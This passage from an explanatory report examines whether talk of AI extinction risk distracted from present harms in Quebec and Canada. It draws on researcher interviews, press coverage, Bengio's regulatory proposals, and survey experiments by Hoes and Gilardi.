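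Critics of this kind see who owns AI as the urgent question, whether or not the machines ever escape their owners' control. This differs from accusing people of spreading fear of extinction for gain, and searches found no statement in which any of the four did so.

Some Canadian researchers did call extinction talk a distraction, but anonymously, in interviews for *Sciences et dissonances*, a report by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues from the Institut national de la recherche scientifique in Montreal. The report drew on 19 videoconference interviews, each lasting one to three hours, held in the summer of 2023. About 63% of the people interviewed worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the rest mainly in the social sciences and humanities. Nine of the 19 were in Quebec. The report belongs to the same international project as the study of Canadian news coverage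 from 2012 to 2021.

Most of these academics and columnists were sceptical of existential risk and preferred to discuss specific problems they considered manageable. One thought the real danger was that people would use AI for tasks it was not clever enough to do. Another compared the famous scientists to priests who mediate between ordinary people and an all-powerful being. Several saw the warnings as a strategy for gaining money or influence. According to one, people like Hinton "stand to earn a lot of money" if they can convince others to fear AI and pay for protection from it. Others argued that a moratorium or strict rules would protect the companies already in the lead, because smaller competitors could not catch up.

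Some of these academics and columnists were less suspicious. One said of Hinton and Bengio that « le cœur est à la bonne place » (their hearts are in the right place) and credited them with giving warnings when other researchers had not. Another accused LeCun of self-interest instead, suggesting that researchers like him reacted fiercely even to mild criticism of AI because they feared losing comfortable jobs and corporate sponsorship.

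These interviews show that some researchers made this criticism, but not how common it was. The team invited 89 specialists, and surprisingly few from Mila and the Vector Institute replied. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues suspected that the people who gave hours of their time were already unhappy with the state of AI research in Canada. Researchers at the well-funded institutes may have had fewer complaints, or may have risked more by voicing them.

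The evidence that fear attracted funding is also weak. The team observed that the Quebec government granted Mila $21 million on 13 April 2023, 22 days after Bengio backed the pause. The grant was for socially beneficial AI, and governments seldom plan spending of that size in three weeks. The report also wrongly lists Hinton as a signatory of the pause letter.

Not everyone who sold AI welcomed the alarm either. In June 2023, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, an article in the English-language business publication The Logic, opened with Nicole Janssen, who ran an AI company in Alberta and had paid the extinction statement little attention because she thought it "so outlandish". Bengio himself named the concentration of power as one of his three main risks. He doubted that markets would prevent it, and wanted mandatory audits and non-profit laboratories to counter it. His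 proposals might still have helped large companies, which can afford to comply with expensive rules, but he plainly did not intend that.

### The opinion pages

Searches found no opinion column from 2023 or 2024 in Le Devoir, La Presse or Radio-Canada that made or rejected the distraction argument, so the views of the academics quoted here don't show what columnists at those outlets thought.

In a footnote to *ChatGPT, qu'es-tu?*, a briefing for the library of Quebec's National Assembly, Audrey Houle (2023) cited a La Presse news article by Karim Benessaieh, dated 29 March 2023 and headlined « Musk, Bengio et un millier d'experts demandent une pause de six mois ». La Presse thus named Bengio, the local scientist, alongside Musk on the day Mila announced that Bengio had signed the call for a pause.

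Martin Patriquin, a Montreal columnist writing in English, took Bengio's fears seriously in *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry*. The column also appeared in The Logic. According to the line above it, the forces that had pushed Google and Facebook into people's lives "already have their grip on the new technology". A reader could thus share Bengio's alarm and still blame the companies.

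### Testing the distraction argument

Bengio refused to choose between present and future risks. In the panel's written answers he asked for laws to protect the public from "all current and anticipated risks", with more scrutiny for the more severe ones. His examples included fraud, disinformation, human rights violations that researchers had already documented, and biological weapons. A University Affairs profile in April 2024 listed surveillance, systemic discrimination and loss of control among the risks that concerned him. Lequesne made a similar proposal for rules that covered every risk with graduated responses.

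The words "more severe" raise the same difficulty again. If regulators scrutinise each danger in proportion to the harm it could do, human extinction will come near the top of the list, however uncertain it is. Some rules also force a choice, because a legislature cannot restrict the release of a powerful model and also let every outside researcher download and inspect it. Bengio wanted governments to register very large models with dangerous programming abilities and keep them off the internet. Richards and colleagues warned that limits on open release, though sensible to someone who fears losing control of AI, could obstruct efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. The distraction argument is most convincing in cases like this, where it concerns the effects of a law rather than just the topic of public debate.

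Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested how talk of existential risk affects public opinion. Their study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. In three preregistered online survey experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

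Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that frightened readers forget about discrimination or job loss.

The survey experiments are weaker evidence about newsrooms and lawmakers. A survey participant can say they are very worried about everything, but an editor has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings, so both must leave something out. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of months of coverage, and did not include French-speaking Quebecers. Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned with priorities in research, funding and regulation, which headlines could change even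 if the public's worries stayed the same.

Events in Quebec give the distraction argument little support, at least for the spring of 2023. Houle's briefing for members of the National Assembly, published four weeks after the pause letter, described the letter in a paragraph and gave most of its space to schools, jobs, copyright and regulation. In the same month, the government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, its advisory body on innovation, to consider how Quebec should govern AI. Nearly 250 experts took part, and the work led to *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024), a report on developing and deploying AI responsibly. This does not prove that the letter helped, but lawmakers and officials were plainly able to work on present harms while the alarm was greatest.

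The two causes also shared advocates. In April 2023, on the podcast episode *(Détours) Robots vs Humanité*, Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila discussed two open letters, one urging caution in AI research and the other urging Ottawa to legislate faster through Bill C-27. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

If talk of extinction had been drawing attention away from present harms, those harms should have received more attention when the talk subsided. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast page from McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes such a lull in March, before Bengio's television appearance in September. According to the page, people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that people who stop discussing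 extinction do not necessarily turn to discrimination or surveillance.
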